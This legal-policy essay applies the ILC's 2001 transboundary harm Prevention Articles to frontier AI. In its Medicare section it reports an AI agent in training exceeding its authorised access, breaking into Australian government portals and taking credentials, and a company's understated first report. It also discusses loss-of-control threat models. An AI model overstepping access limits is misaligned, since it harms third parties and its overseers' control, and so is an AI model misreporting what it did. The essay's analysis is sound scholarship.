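# The ILC Prevention Articles and AI Risk That Every State Shares

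## What do the Prevention Articles require, and what makes an AI risk shared?

The Prevention Articles are 19 draft rules of international law about dangerous activities that a state allows on its territory and that could injure people, property or the environment in another state. The International Law Commission (ILC), the UN expert body that drafts and clarifies rules of international law, set them out in *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), along with a paragraph-by-paragraph explanation known as the Commentary. Its members reasoned from industrial cases such as smelters, reservoirs, nuclear plants and polluted rivers. The same rules might also apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of training and running them. Some of the harm that people fear from frontier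 AI would reach every state, including the one where it began.

The Articles are not a treaty, so they do not bind states as such. The ILC drafted them in the form of a framework convention and recommended that the UN General Assembly adopt them, but the Assembly only took note of them, according to Pemmaraju (2023), *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. (Pemmaraju was the ILC's Special Rapporteur on the topic, the member who prepares the drafts.) The United Nations' web page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in July 2015, lists no treaty based on the text. Some of the Articles' content still binds states as customary international law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as law. The ILC points out that the International Court of Justice (ICJ), in its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, had already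 confirmed that the basic principle of preventing harm to other states is part of international law. Whether each procedural step is also customary law is a separate question, so "must" below refers to what the Articles would require.

Since 1955 the ILC had been studying state responsibility, the law of what follows when a state does something wrongful. That work left a gap, because a nuclear plant or a rocket launch can injure people abroad even when it is lawful and its operators take due care. In 1978 the ILC opened a separate topic for such cases. Its first rapporteur, Robert Quentin-Baxter, wanted states to build regimes that would regulate dangerous activities "without recourse to prohibition", as Pemmaraju quotes him. In 1992 the ILC split prevention from compensation. The 2001 Articles deal with prevention, and a set of principles on allocating loss followed in 2006. This history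 explains why the Articles cover only activities that international law does not prohibit, and why they deal with the period before any harm occurs.

### The sequence of duties

The Prevention Articles define the state of origin as the state in whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction or control, an activity takes place or is planned. A state likely to be affected is any other state that faces a risk of significant harm from the activity, and there may be more than one. Transboundary harm is harm in a place over which another state has jurisdiction or control, and that state need not be a neighbour of the state of origin. The definition excludes the global commons, such as the high seas, except where a state's ships or platforms are harmed there.

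Suppose a company wants to build a pesticide plant on a river in State A, just upstream of the border with State B. Article 6 requires State A to have a permit system, so the company cannot start without official authorization. The company needs new authorization for any major change that could raise or alter the risk, and the ILC's examples include extra production capacity and the large-scale use of new technology. A plant that was already running when State A took on these duties must also come under the permit system, although the ILC recognizes that its operator may need time to comply.

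The permit is one of the last steps. Article 7 requires State A to base its decision on an assessment of the harm the plant could do across the border. The company will normally carry out the assessment under State A's guidelines, but the ILC presumes that State A will name an authority to evaluate it and will accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. National law determines most of what the assessment contains, but the assessment must cover possible effects on people, property and the environment in State B.

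If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, Article 8 requires State A to notify State B, to pass on the technical information behind the assessment, and then to wait. It may not decide on the permit until State B has answered, for which State B has at most six months. Either state can ask for consultations under Article 9. The two then look for preventive measures that both can accept, on the basis of what the Articles call an equitable balance of interests. Article 10 lists factors for striking that balance, among them:

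- the degree of risk, and the means of preventing or repairing the harm;
- the plant's social, economic and technical value to State A, set against the potential harm to State B;
- what prevention would cost, and whether State B would pay part of it;
- whether the company could build elsewhere or use a safer process;
- the standards that State B applies to comparable plants of its own.

The ILC did not rank these factors. State A makes the decision after the consultations. Under Article 9(3), it may authorize the plant over State B's objections as long as it takes State B's interests into account.

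State A might also never notify State B, perhaps because it concluded in good faith that the plant was harmless. Article 11 lets State B request notification if it documents its reasons, which have to amount to more than a vague apprehension. If State A still sees no need to notify and State B is not satisfied, the two must consult promptly. During those talks, State B can ask State A to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, to suspend the activity for a reasonable period.

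Once the plant is running, Article 12 requires both states to exchange information relevant to prevention. That duty can continue after the plant closes if dangerous material remains, as it does at a nuclear installation. Article 13 requires both states to inform the people at risk and find out their views. Article 14 lets State A withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its national security, but State A must still provide as much information as it can. In the ILC's view, that includes a general description of the risk and of the type and extent of harm. Article 16 requires contingency plans. If a tank bursts, Article 17 requires State A to warn State B without delay and by the fastest means it has.

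Article 19 covers disputes. If the two states cannot agree within six months on how to settle one, either can insist on an impartial fact-finding commission. Both must consider the commission's report in good faith, but neither has to accept its findings.

### Due diligence

Article 3 underlies these steps. It obliges the state of origin to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm abroad or, where it cannot rule that harm out, to make it as unlikely as possible. The ILC describes this as a duty of due diligence, which a state meets by its conduct, even if harm still occurs. If a tank bursts at the plant, whether State A has broken Article 3 depends on whether it had a sound permit system, checked the plant properly and enforced its rules.

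A 1986 accident on the Rhine illustrates the second case. A fire at a Sandoz warehouse near Basel sent chemicals down the river, and the International Law Commission notes that the Swiss government acknowledged a lack of due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry. The operator was a private company, and Switzerland answered for its own regulation. This fits the Articles' general approach, under which a state must set up and apply a suitable regulatory framework when private firms carry out the activity, but need not run the operation itself. Most frontier AI developers are also private firms.

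A state must take the care expected of "a good Government", one with a legal system and enough resources to control and monitor the activity. The ILC expects more of rich states with developed institutions than of poor ones, but it requires a minimum of vigilance from all. It also drew on the nineteenth-century *Alabama* arbitration between the United States and the United Kingdom, in which Britain argued for a national standard, the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic concerns. The tribunal rejected this argument and criticised the British case for overlooking a government's obligation to amend its laws when they are insufficient. A state of origin therefore cannot excuse itself by saying that its laws gave it no power over the plant, or over an AI laboratory.

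A state must take more care as the danger increases. The ILC expects much stricter policies and more vigorous enforcement for what it calls ultrahazardous activities, which rarely go wrong but could do grave harm when they do. The standard also changes over time, so the state has to keep up with technology. If the damage could be serious or irreversible, the state may have to act before the science is certain.

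The ILC argued for years about whether a state should answer for risks it did not know about. Pemmaraju relates the dispute to the gas disaster at Bhopal in India, where the American company Union Carbide controlled the chemical plant. Developing countries objected to answering for risks that only a foreign multinational understood. In 1989 the rapporteur, Julio Barbosa, proposed that a state should be accountable only if it knew, or had the means of knowing, that the activity was dangerous. He later changed this to a presumption that the state did know, which did not satisfy those countries. Under the final Commentary, a state's duties cover only risks of significant harm that it knew or should have known about. A state cannot avoid them by deliberately staying ignorant, because it has a continuing duty to find out which activities on its territory carry such a risk.

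### The threshold of risk

These duties apply only to activities that carry a risk of "causing significant transboundary harm". Under Article 2(a), this includes a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The International Law Commission defined risk and harm together, so the threshold depends on the combined effect of how likely an accident is and how bad it would be.

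"Significant" harm has to be more than detectable, with a real and measurable effect on something like health, industry or agriculture, but it need not be serious or substantial. A pesticide plant that leaks a little every month and damages State B's fisheries would meet the threshold because the harm is highly probable. A plant with an excellent record that could, in one rare failure, poison the drinking water of a whole region would meet it because the possible harm is disastrous. A very low probability of harm that is significant but not disastrous would not meet it.

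The second route matters most for frontier AI, because the worst outcomes that researchers discuss are neither frequent nor well measured. The ILC set no minimum probability for a risk of disaster to count. It did say that whether a risk exists depends on what a properly informed observer would have appreciated at the time, so neither a developer's belief that its model is safe nor a critic's fear settles the matter. This test helps less with AI than with a chemical plant, where an informed observer can consult decades of accident records.

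### When an AI risk is shared

From here on, a shared AI risk means one that several states could create and whose harm could reach every state, including the state of origin. The pesticide plant has neither feature. It threatens the people downstream, and another state's plant on a different river is a separate danger with different victims. A risk can also have only one of the features. Many states run chemical plants, each of which endangers only a few neighbours, and one can imagine an experiment that would endanger the whole world but that only one state could carry out.

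Current scientific literature supports the claim that AI harm can cross borders. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers often build systems in one jurisdiction for use in others, and that harm may occur somewhere other than where the system was built or trained. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on that report, though it does not state the views of their governments. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which carries the names of Renmin University of China and a Beijing safety institute, also describes the risks as having "cross-border dimensions".

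Harm can cross a border without reaching every state, however. If a fraud ring uses a model built abroad to rob pensioners in one country, the harm is cross-border but most of the world is untouched. Only some of the dangers that Bengio and colleagues describe could plausibly affect every state. The clearest is loss of control, which they describe as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Nothing in that description limits the harm to one territory or excludes the state whose laboratory built the system. The same is true of a contagious pathogen made with a model's help. The evidence for both dangers is thin. From research published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. They also judged that it remained hard to say how far material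 barriers still hold back people trying to make biological weapons.

The evidence for several possible sources is firmer. According to figures that Bengio and colleagues reproduce, 64.5% of the notable AI models developed in 2024 came from the United States, 24.2% from China, and a little over a tenth from the rest of the world. These shares overstate how many countries work at the frontier, because a model can count as "notable" through citations or a training cost above one million dollars. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps the number of possible sources small for now, though still more than one.

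Applying the Articles to such a risk assumes that frontier AI development can count as a hazardous activity and that its harms can count as caused through the activity's "physical consequences", as Article 1 requires.

Both assumptions are disputed. The ILC's decision not to list the covered activities, because fast-moving technology would soon make a list out of date, supports the first. But the Commentary also locates most risk in the particular application and manner of operation, which a critic could take to mean that the danger lies in what users do with a model and not in its development. The second assumption is weaker. To exclude harm from monetary or socio-economic policy, the ILC required that the harm come from a physical quality of the activity itself. Its example is a weapons stockpile, which is covered because explosives may blow up by accident. The chance that someone will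 fire the weapons in a war doesn't count, because it is not a consequence of storing them. By that reasoning, there is a stronger case for covering an AI system that escapes control and damages a power grid than a model that a terrorist consults. It makes sense to grant both assumptions for the sake of argument, because if the Articles don't cover AI, there is no need to ask whether their procedure suits a shared risk.

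## Are the Articles limited to two states?

The Prevention Articles are often called bilateral, and the pesticide plant example did involve one state that took a risk and one that faced it. But the Articles are not limited to a pair of states, usually neighbours, as the label may suggest. The label is largely right if it means that in every case one state is the source of the danger, other states are its possible victims, and no state is both. This division of roles makes the Articles hard to apply to an AI risk that every state shares.

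### How many states can be at risk

Under Article 2(c), harm can be transboundary "whether or not the States concerned share a common border". The Articles therefore treat reactor fallout that lands three countries away in the same way as fumes that drift across a border. The International Law Commission (ILC) also covered activities at sea, so the definition includes damage a ship on the high seas does to another state's coast. The ILC added that it could not forecast every form transboundary harm might take.

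Article 2(e) defines the "State likely to be affected" as "the State or States" at risk, so the term can cover several states even though the later articles mostly use the singular. When Article 8 requires State A to notify the state likely to be affected, State A must notify every state at risk. The International Law Commission provides that if State A makes a diligent effort but still misses some of these states before it authorizes the plant, it must notify them once it learns of the danger and has had a reasonable time to identify them.

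Article 11 comes closest to limiting the Articles to two states. If a state asks to be notified, is refused, and is not satisfied with the reasons, "the two States" must consult. But in its Commentary on that article, the International Law Commission explains that several states may share the same fear, and it describes the consultations as being with "the other State (or States)". The phrase "the two States" therefore sets no limit and looks like loose drafting.

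Under Article 12, the International Law Commission (ILC) has states exchange information directly because the activities "are most likely to involve a few States". It also had neighbouring states in mind, saying that a site's closeness to the border may be a sign that the Articles apply, and that a state at risk may know better than anyone which of its zones near the border are most vulnerable. These remarks are expectations about typical cases, such as smelters and rivers, and don't narrow the definitions. In the same passage on Article 12, the ILC says that information that matters to a large number of states can pass through other channels, such as an international organization. It also suggests that states prepare emergency plans through joint commissions with members from every state concerned.

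The Articles set no upper limit on the number of states likely to be affected. If an activity in one member of the United Nations carried a risk of disastrous harm to the whole world, the other 192 members would all be states likely to be affected.

Article 4 requires the "States concerned" to cooperate. A defender of the bilateral description could point to the Commentary, where the International Law Commission (ILC) limits that phrase to the state of origin and the states at risk. Suppose that State C lies far from the pesticide plant but makes the best safety valves for it. The ILC encourages State C to help but puts no legal duty on it. In this sense, the Articles place duties only on the states involved in a particular danger. If a risk reaches everyone, however, every state apart from the state of origin is at risk and would have to cooperate in good faith.

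### Identifying the state of origin

To apply any of these duties, we first have to identify the state of origin. Article 2(d) links a state to an activity if the activity is in the state's territory, under its jurisdiction, or under its control. The International Law Commission puts territory first. If the plant stands in State A, that is conclusive evidence that State A has jurisdiction over it. If State C also claims jurisdiction, perhaps because a State C company owns the plant, State A's claim prevails. By this rule, India would be the state of origin for the chemical plant at Bhopal, even though an American company controlled it.

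Other instruments, such as the 1972 Stockholm Declaration on the environment and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, refer only to "jurisdiction or control". The ILC says in the adopted Commentary that it added "territory" to stress the territorial link where there is one. In a draft of June 2001, the International Law Commission (2001) had also cited uncertainty about how far international law lets a state exercise jurisdiction over activities outside its borders. Relying on territory avoids that uncertainty in most cases.

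Territory does not always determine which state has the duties of prevention. A foreign ship has a right of innocent passage through a state's coastal waters, which limits the coastal state's authority over it. If the ship causes the harm, the International Law Commission (ILC) assigns the duties to the flag state, the state whose flag the ship flies. The high seas and outer space are not part of any state's territory, so the duties there depend on jurisdiction, the authority that international law gives a state over an activity. The usual example is the flag state's authority over its ships. The ILC acknowledged that questions of jurisdiction are complex and sometimes the core of a dispute, and that the Articles do not resolve all of them.

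Control covers a state that runs a place without a legal right to be there, as after an unlawful occupation or annexation. Here the International Law Commission relied on the ICJ's advisory opinion on Namibia. The Court found that South Africa had no title to administer Namibia and had to withdraw, but that it remained answerable to other states for how it used its power there, because responsibility rests on "physical control of a territory, and not sovereignty or legitimacy of title". Without this third link, an occupying state could escape the duty of prevention by arguing that its own presence was illegal.

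When more than one state has jurisdiction over the same activity, the International Law Commission (ILC) says they must comply "individually and, when appropriate, jointly". Each state therefore has its own duty and cannot excuse itself by saying that another was in charge. The adopted Commentary does not explain when joint compliance is appropriate or how the states should divide the work. The ILC's June draft had another paragraph, about waters off a coast where different states hold different powers at the same time. That paragraph required the state with authority over the particular activity to comply, but the ILC left it out of the final version.

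Under the Articles' rule on concurrent jurisdiction, several states can be states of origin, but only for a single activity that falls under the jurisdiction of all of them. If State A and State B each run a dangerous plant, each is the state of origin only for its own plant and does not share the other's duties. The rule is harder to apply to an AI system whose developer, data centres and users are in different countries.

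### The line between source and victim

The strongest evidence for the bilateral description is in the Commentary on Article 2, where the International Law Commission says it wants "to be able to draw a line and clearly distinguish" between the state that conducts an activity and the state that suffers its effects. Article 2 defines harm as transboundary only if it occurs in a place that belongs to or is controlled by a state other than the state of origin. A state of origin can therefore never be a state likely to be affected by its own activity, however severe the harm inside its borders. The Commission confirms in its Commentary on Article 1 that the Articles do not apply if the harm could occur only in the state of origin.

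The same idea appeared early in the ILC's work on the topic. According to Pemmaraju, Quentin-Baxter wrote in 1983 that a state owes other states a duty to try to contain any danger that begins on its territory or under its control, and that, where it can, it should settle the terms with the states in danger. His formula places the duty on one state but doesn't limit the number of states to which it is owed.

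An activity that endangers people in the state of origin can still fall under the Articles. A plant that could poison both banks of a border river is covered because of the danger to the far bank. The state of origin must also inform its own people and hear their views, since the International Law Commission specifies that this duty under Article 13 covers the public of any of the states concerned, "whether their own or that of other States". Notification and consultation, though, are only for other governments.

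A state's role also depends on the activity, so State B may be at risk from State A's plant while being the state of origin for its own plant that threatens State A. The International Law Commission recognized that states "have impacts on each other" and considered these mutual impacts tolerable as long as they stayed below the level of significant harm. Above that level, the Articles would treat the two plants as separate cases, each with its own assessment, notification and consultations. A government negotiating over both might well link them, which the Articles don't forbid, but no provision requires anyone to consider the two dangers together.

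The rules on disputes also assume two sides. Article 19(4) covers the membership of a fact-finding commission when more than one state is on one side. If three states complain about State A's plant and cannot agree on a common member, each may nominate its own, and State A may then nominate three. With the chair, the commission would have seven members. This works for a handful of complainants, but if all the other 192 UN members complained and each insisted on its own nominee, the commission would have 385 members. States would surely agree on common members long before that, but the rule suggests that the ILC designed this procedure for small groups, even though its definitions allow large ones.

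### The smelter and the river

The Articles take a two-sided form partly because of the material the ILC worked from. The ILC cited the Trail Smelter arbitration between the United States and Canada as an authority for the principle of prevention, and cited it again when explaining the threshold of harm, the duty to authorize activities and the duty to assess risk.

A Canadian company ran a zinc and lead smelter at Trail, British Columbia, in a gorge on the Columbia River about seven miles from the US border. According to InforMEA, the smelter's sulphur dioxide fumes damaged trees, soil and crops in Washington State. A commission that the two countries had set up under a 1909 treaty on boundary waters investigated. Its 1931 report, reprinted by the United Nations, recommended compensation and a reduction in the fumes. In 1935 the two governments signed a convention under which Canada paid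 $350,000 for all damage before 1932. They sent the later damage, and what the smelter should do in future, to a tribunal with one American, one Canadian and a Belgian chairman.

The tribunal toured the affected area and the smelter in July 1937. According to InforMEA, it awarded a further $78,000 in 1938 for damage between 1932 and 1937. The tribunal thought the data too poor for a final ruling on the smelter's future operation, so it set up a temporary regime and took until 1941 to finish. In the final award it held that no state has the right to use its territory, or to let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state's territory. This applied only if the case was of serious consequence and there was clear and convincing evidence of the injury. The tribunal found no new damage since the 1938 award, but it ordered the smelter not to cause any and held Canada responsible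 in international law for the smelter's conduct.

The facts of the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941) were unusually simple for a pollution dispute. According to the award, the fumes came from a single known plant in a narrow valley, and the evidence covered an area that ended about 41 miles south of the border. The governments had installed automatic recorders to measure the gas. Canada had already accepted international responsibility for the damage when it signed the convention, so the source state was not in dispute. The tribunal described the dispute as one "between two Governments" and did not rule on claims by individual farmers.

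The tribunal also had no reason to consider harm in Canada, because every question in the 1935 convention concerned damage in Washington State or measures to prevent it. The fumes crossed about seven miles of British Columbia before reaching Washington, but any damage along the way was Canada's concern. The Prevention Articles likewise leave each state to deal with the harm its activities cause at home. That is sensible when a government can be expected to protect its own territory, and Canada had every legal means to do so.

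The ILC's other model was the 1997 Convention on the Law of the Non-navigational Uses of International Watercourses, a treaty about how states should share rivers and lakes that cross borders. The ILC had completed its own articles on the subject in 1994. Pemmaraju reports that when an ILC working group put together a full draft on transboundary harm in 1996, it followed the lead of that work. The links are still visible in the 2001 text, where the ILC itself pointed them out:

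| Prevention Articles | Subject | Watercourses Convention | The ILC's account of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Factors for balancing interests | Article 6 | Inspiration |
| Article 11 | A state that received no notification | Article 18 | Similar provision |
| Article 14 | Security and industrial secrets | Article 31 | Similar exception, for security |
| Article 15 | Equal access to courts for foreign victims | Article 32 | Basis |
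| Article 16 | Contingency plans | Article 28(4) | Basis |
| Article 17 | Emergency warnings | Article 28(2) | Basis |
| Article 19 | Fact-finding commission | Article 33 | Cross-reference |

A river can have many states along it, so the river model may help to explain why the Articles are not limited to two. It also explains the direction of the duties. Water flows downhill, so when one state plans a dam or a factory, the others can usually work out which states are downstream.

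The Articles place more of the responsibility for emergency planning on one state than their model, the Watercourses Convention, does. Article 28(4) of the Convention provides that, when necessary, "watercourse States shall jointly develop contingency plans". When the International Law Commission adapted this provision as Article 16, it gave the duty to the state of origin, with help from the states at risk and from international organizations where appropriate. The Commission also narrowed the duty to warn of emergencies. Under the Convention a state must warn both the other states at risk and the competent international organizations, while Article 17 mentions only the states. Both changes make sense for a chemical plant, which one state has authorized and can inspect. They are less suitable for an emergency that threatens many states at once, when joint plans and a central point for warnings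 would save time.

Court practice has stayed close to this pattern too. According to Pemmaraju, *Pulp Mills* (2010) was the first case in which the ICJ dealt with the due diligence and cooperation that the duty of prevention involves. That case was also between two states, Argentina and Uruguay, and concerned mills on the river that forms their border.

The ILC itself later separated the two kinds of harm. Brunnée and Schrijver (2023), in *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Global Commons*, an interim report for a society of international lawyers, compare the 2001 Articles with the guidelines on protecting the atmosphere that the ILC completed in 2021. The guidelines use "atmospheric pollution" for air pollution that crosses from one state into another, and "atmospheric degradation" for global problems such as ozone depletion and climate change. A state that contributes to a global problem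 is both a source and a victim. The 2001 Articles have no such second category, so a state whose AI laboratory threatens the whole world has the same duty as one whose reactor threatens forty others, which is to notify each government at risk. It would have 192 governments to notify, but it would not itself count as a state at risk, even if its own people would be the first to suffer.

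## Which AI harms have one source and separate victims?

The Prevention Articles assume that one state creates a danger and other states face it. Some AI harms fit this assumption as well as the Trail smelter did, but others do not fit it at all. The fit depends on how far the harm reaches and whether one state's activity is enough to cause it. These two factors divide AI harms into four patterns.

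| Pattern | Example | Are the source and the victims different states? |
|---|---|---|
| One source, one victim state | In June 2026 an agent that an American company was training opened non-public files on an Australian government portal | Yes |
| One source, many victim states | One company's agents break into the systems of organisations in a dozen countries | Yes, apart from any victims at home |
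| One source, every state a victim | An AI system escapes its developer's control, or a terrorist uses a model to make a contagious pathogen | No, because the source state suffers too |
| Many sources, every state a victim | Laboratories in several countries cut safety tests short to keep up with one another | No, and no single laboratory accounts for the whole risk |

Even a small AI harm can have its source in one country and its victim in another. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026), a study of liability for AI harms that cross borders, gives the example of a regional mayor in Australia who considered suing OpenAI, an American company, after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The claim went no further, but it raised the questions of which country's courts should hear it and which country's law should apply. The Articles would not cover an injury to one man's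 reputation, but a breach of government systems is closer to the kind of case they were written for.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. The model worked as an agent, carrying out tasks in many steps on its own, such as searching websites. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent gained non-public access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for data on Australia's national health insurance. It retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, read source code, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent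 had accessed anyone's medical records.

OpenAI's first notice to Australia had been more reassuring. In an email quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the company mentioned program files, settings and a list of files, but reported "no evidence" that the model had accessed credentials. A briefing for the responsible minister repeated that assurance eight days later.

OpenAI also reported activity at three other public bodies. Its agents obtained configuration data and operational logs from the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, and configuration data and aggregate survey results from Victoria's health department. The statistics they took from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare appear to have been public already. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had at first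 called these three contacts "entirely normal".

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 84 |
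| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney | 109 |

Some accounts, including The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), date the access to 18 June. The difference is probably due to time zones, since the access happened between four and five in the morning in eastern Australia, when it was still the previous day in the United States.

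Article 17 requires the state of origin to warn the states at risk of an emergency "without delay" and by the fastest means it has, and to pass on the relevant information available. If we treat OpenAI's home country as the state of origin, the duty to warn Australia fell on the US government. According to Information Age's timeline, Australia first heard of the breach from OpenAI. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach otherwise.

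A government cannot warn others about an incident that its own companies have kept from it, so to comply with Article 17 a state first needs a domestic reporting rule. Such rules were patchy in the United States. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished in July, notes that California required developers to report critical safety incidents while Congress was still debating reporting rules.

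If we apply "without delay" to the company anyway, the 83 days divide into 54 in which the agent's activity went unnoticed and 29 in which OpenAI knew and did not tell Australia. OpenAI could not report activity it had not noticed, but due diligence also includes looking for it. The company says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and called in its staff, which suggests that earlier detection was feasible. The 29 days are harder to defend. Kwon said the company wanted to understand more of the facts first, but Article 17 requires only the information that is available, so a state should send what it has and follow up with the rest. Kwon also told the hearing that it is "better to inform even with partial information".

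OpenAI's 29 days was also almost ten times the reporting window in New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI. That window is about 72 hours, according to GCSP, whose article recommends a similar one everywhere. OpenAI was much faster soon afterwards. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that the company alerted New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, about a week before the hearing.

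OpenAI also chose a slow channel, an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public, and nobody there read the message for almost 36 hours. Yet the company had a team in Australia, which the country's signals intelligence agency contacted a few days later. Australia then took more than a week to pass the news from the agency to the prime minister's office. Even a warning that fully complies with Article 17 can be delayed for a week inside the government that receives it.

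The breach itself probably wouldn't count as significant harm. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach's direct implications minor, and Services Australia rated its impact as low. The agency had to take the portal offline and check its systems, and the government set up a taskforce, but this disruption is small compared with ruined crops or a poisoned river. However, whether the Articles apply depends on the harm an activity might cause, and the activity here was training capable agents with live internet access and reduced safeguards. The same agents might have reached something more dangerous than a statistics portal.

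The Medicare breach also bears on the objection that the danger of AI lies in what users do with a model and not in its development. No user was involved. The developer was running its own model, and the harm came from the way it ran the model, much as an explosion in a weapons depot comes from the way the army stores its shells. Whether opening files on a distant server is a "physical consequence" of training remains open, but shutting down a hospital's power supply would clearly be one.

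The source and the victim are easy to identify after the event, but would have been much harder to identify beforehand. The company in the pesticide plant example can look at a map and see who lives downstream. OpenAI drew its training tasks from a broad collection of research questions, and an agent looking for an answer could have tried government sites in any country that had published relevant statistics. Nothing about the training run would have shown that Australia, rather than Canada or Japan, was likely to be affected.

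### From one victim to many

The Medicare breach was one of a series. By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents in which its agents had acted against their users' intentions, according to Information Age. That figure does not show how many countries the organisations were in. The company was still looking for more incidents, reviewing about 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than half a million US dollars a day, and had gone back to tests from November 2025.

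The Articles would treat the victims of this series differently. OpenAI began its review because its agents had hacked Hugging Face, an American technology firm, in July. If the United States was the state of origin, that hack does not count as transboundary harm, because the harm must occur in another state. The breach in Australia does count, although the same company's agents caused both. This distinction is awkward for a prevention regime, since the Hugging Face hack prompted the review that found the Australian breach.

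The Articles can handle one source with many victims. AI makes these cases more likely because developers sell the same model in many markets at once. If a model gives wrong medical advice in every country where patients use it, the victims are numerous and scattered but still separate from the source.

### When the source is also a victim

Governments increasingly list loss of control and contagious pathogens made with AI's help, the two dangers most likely to reach the state that caused them. The article that GCSP republished describes four extreme risks that recur in official documents from otherwise hostile powers: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot predict or control. The article claims that almost no government disputes the biological danger. It calls loss of control the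 most debated of the four and concedes that the science is uncertain, although a heading introduces all four as risks nobody disputes. The article also promotes a report that calls for a global compact on these risks, so its author has a reason to stress agreement. Governments can also agree that a danger deserves attention but disagree about how likely it is.

The scientific assessments are more cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges current systems not yet capable of a loss of control, and leaves open how much practical obstacles hinder the making of biological weapons. Besides a pathogen design, a group needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and a model that helps with the design may leave those other obstacles in place. Tran likewise describes the likelihood, causes and timing of AI catastrophes as contested among both technical and policy specialists. Tran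 sets them apart because no single state would have the capacity to regulate or repair the consequences.

The events of June 2026 add a little to this evidence. At several institutions, an agent went beyond what its developer had authorised, and the developer didn't notice for weeks. This was a limited failure of control. A lasting loss of control would probably require the agent to copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it did either. OpenAI described the agent as still trying to answer the question it had been set.

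Some researchers think a global catastrophe is unlikely. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organisations will not entrust important decisions to a system until it has proved reliable in less important ones, so people should notice a dangerous system before it has much power. They regard catastrophic loss of control as a speculative risk. They would put most defences against deliberate misuse outside the model, for instance by making likely targets harder to attack. Their argument about reliability has some force, since companies do test products before relying on them. But the Medicare breach happened during training, before anyone had decided to trust the model with anything. Gradual adoption can't protect outsiders from a model that its developer has connected to the internet but not yet deployed.

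This disagreement matters less under the Articles than it may seem. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of a worldwide disaster at one in a thousand. The Articles would still apply, because they cover a low probability of disastrous harm and set no minimum probability. The sceptic would have to show that the danger is too speculative for a properly informed observer to recognise as a risk. That would be hard to show because many governments already include the danger in their assessments, though those assessments could be mistaken.

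If such a disaster happened, the state of origin would suffer along with the others. The Articles do not count that harm, but the prospect of it gives the state's government a strong reason to prevent the disaster, probably a stronger one than Canada had to protect farms in Washington State. Even so, a government may tolerate a danger to its own people if it fears that a rival will otherwise build the same system first. The last row of the table covers the case where several governments reason this way. Each laboratory that shortens its tests adds to the danger and gives the others a reason to do the same. Later sections cover how these risks add up and who should decide about them.

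### Which state answers for an AI system?

So far the United States has served as the example of a state of origin because OpenAI is American, but the Articles do not assign that role by nationality. Suppose that a developer in State A trains a model in a State B data centre owned by a cloud company from State C. A customer in State D then uses the model to run an agent that damages the power grid in State E. State E is plainly the victim, but any of the other four could be the state of origin.

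The answer depends first on which activity we consider hazardous. If the danger arises in training, as it did in the Medicare case, the computing takes place in State B. The International Law Commission treats territory as decisive, so State B would have to authorise the training run, assess the risk and notify other states. State B's territorial claim would prevail over State C's link to the cloud company. State A's position is less clear. The developer's engineers design and direct the run from offices in State A, and if their work counts as part of the activity, the activity takes place in both State A and State B. The rule that territory prevails does not decide between two territorial claims. The better reading is probably that both states have jurisdiction and have to comply.

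The International Law Commission's Articles define the state of origin as the one where hazardous activities "are planned or are carried out". The word "planned" more naturally covers activities that have not started yet, such as a plant whose company is still seeking a permit. A lawyer could argue that it makes State A a state of origin, because State A plans the training that State B carries out. But it would be surprising if the ILC had meant to place duties on every country in which a company draws up its plans.

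The Articles also use the term "control", which, as in the Namibia case, means a state's power over a place, not a developer's power over its model. In the example, State A does not govern the data centre, and the developer is not a state.

The dispute over Bhopal shows why it matters which state has to answer for harm. State B could be in India's position if it offers cheap electricity and land for data centres but has nobody who can judge what happens inside them. It can order the operator to disconnect the machines, but it can't easily tell whether an agent's training is dangerous and has little influence over the developer's methods. State A is better able to judge the training and influence the methods if it supervises its developers properly.

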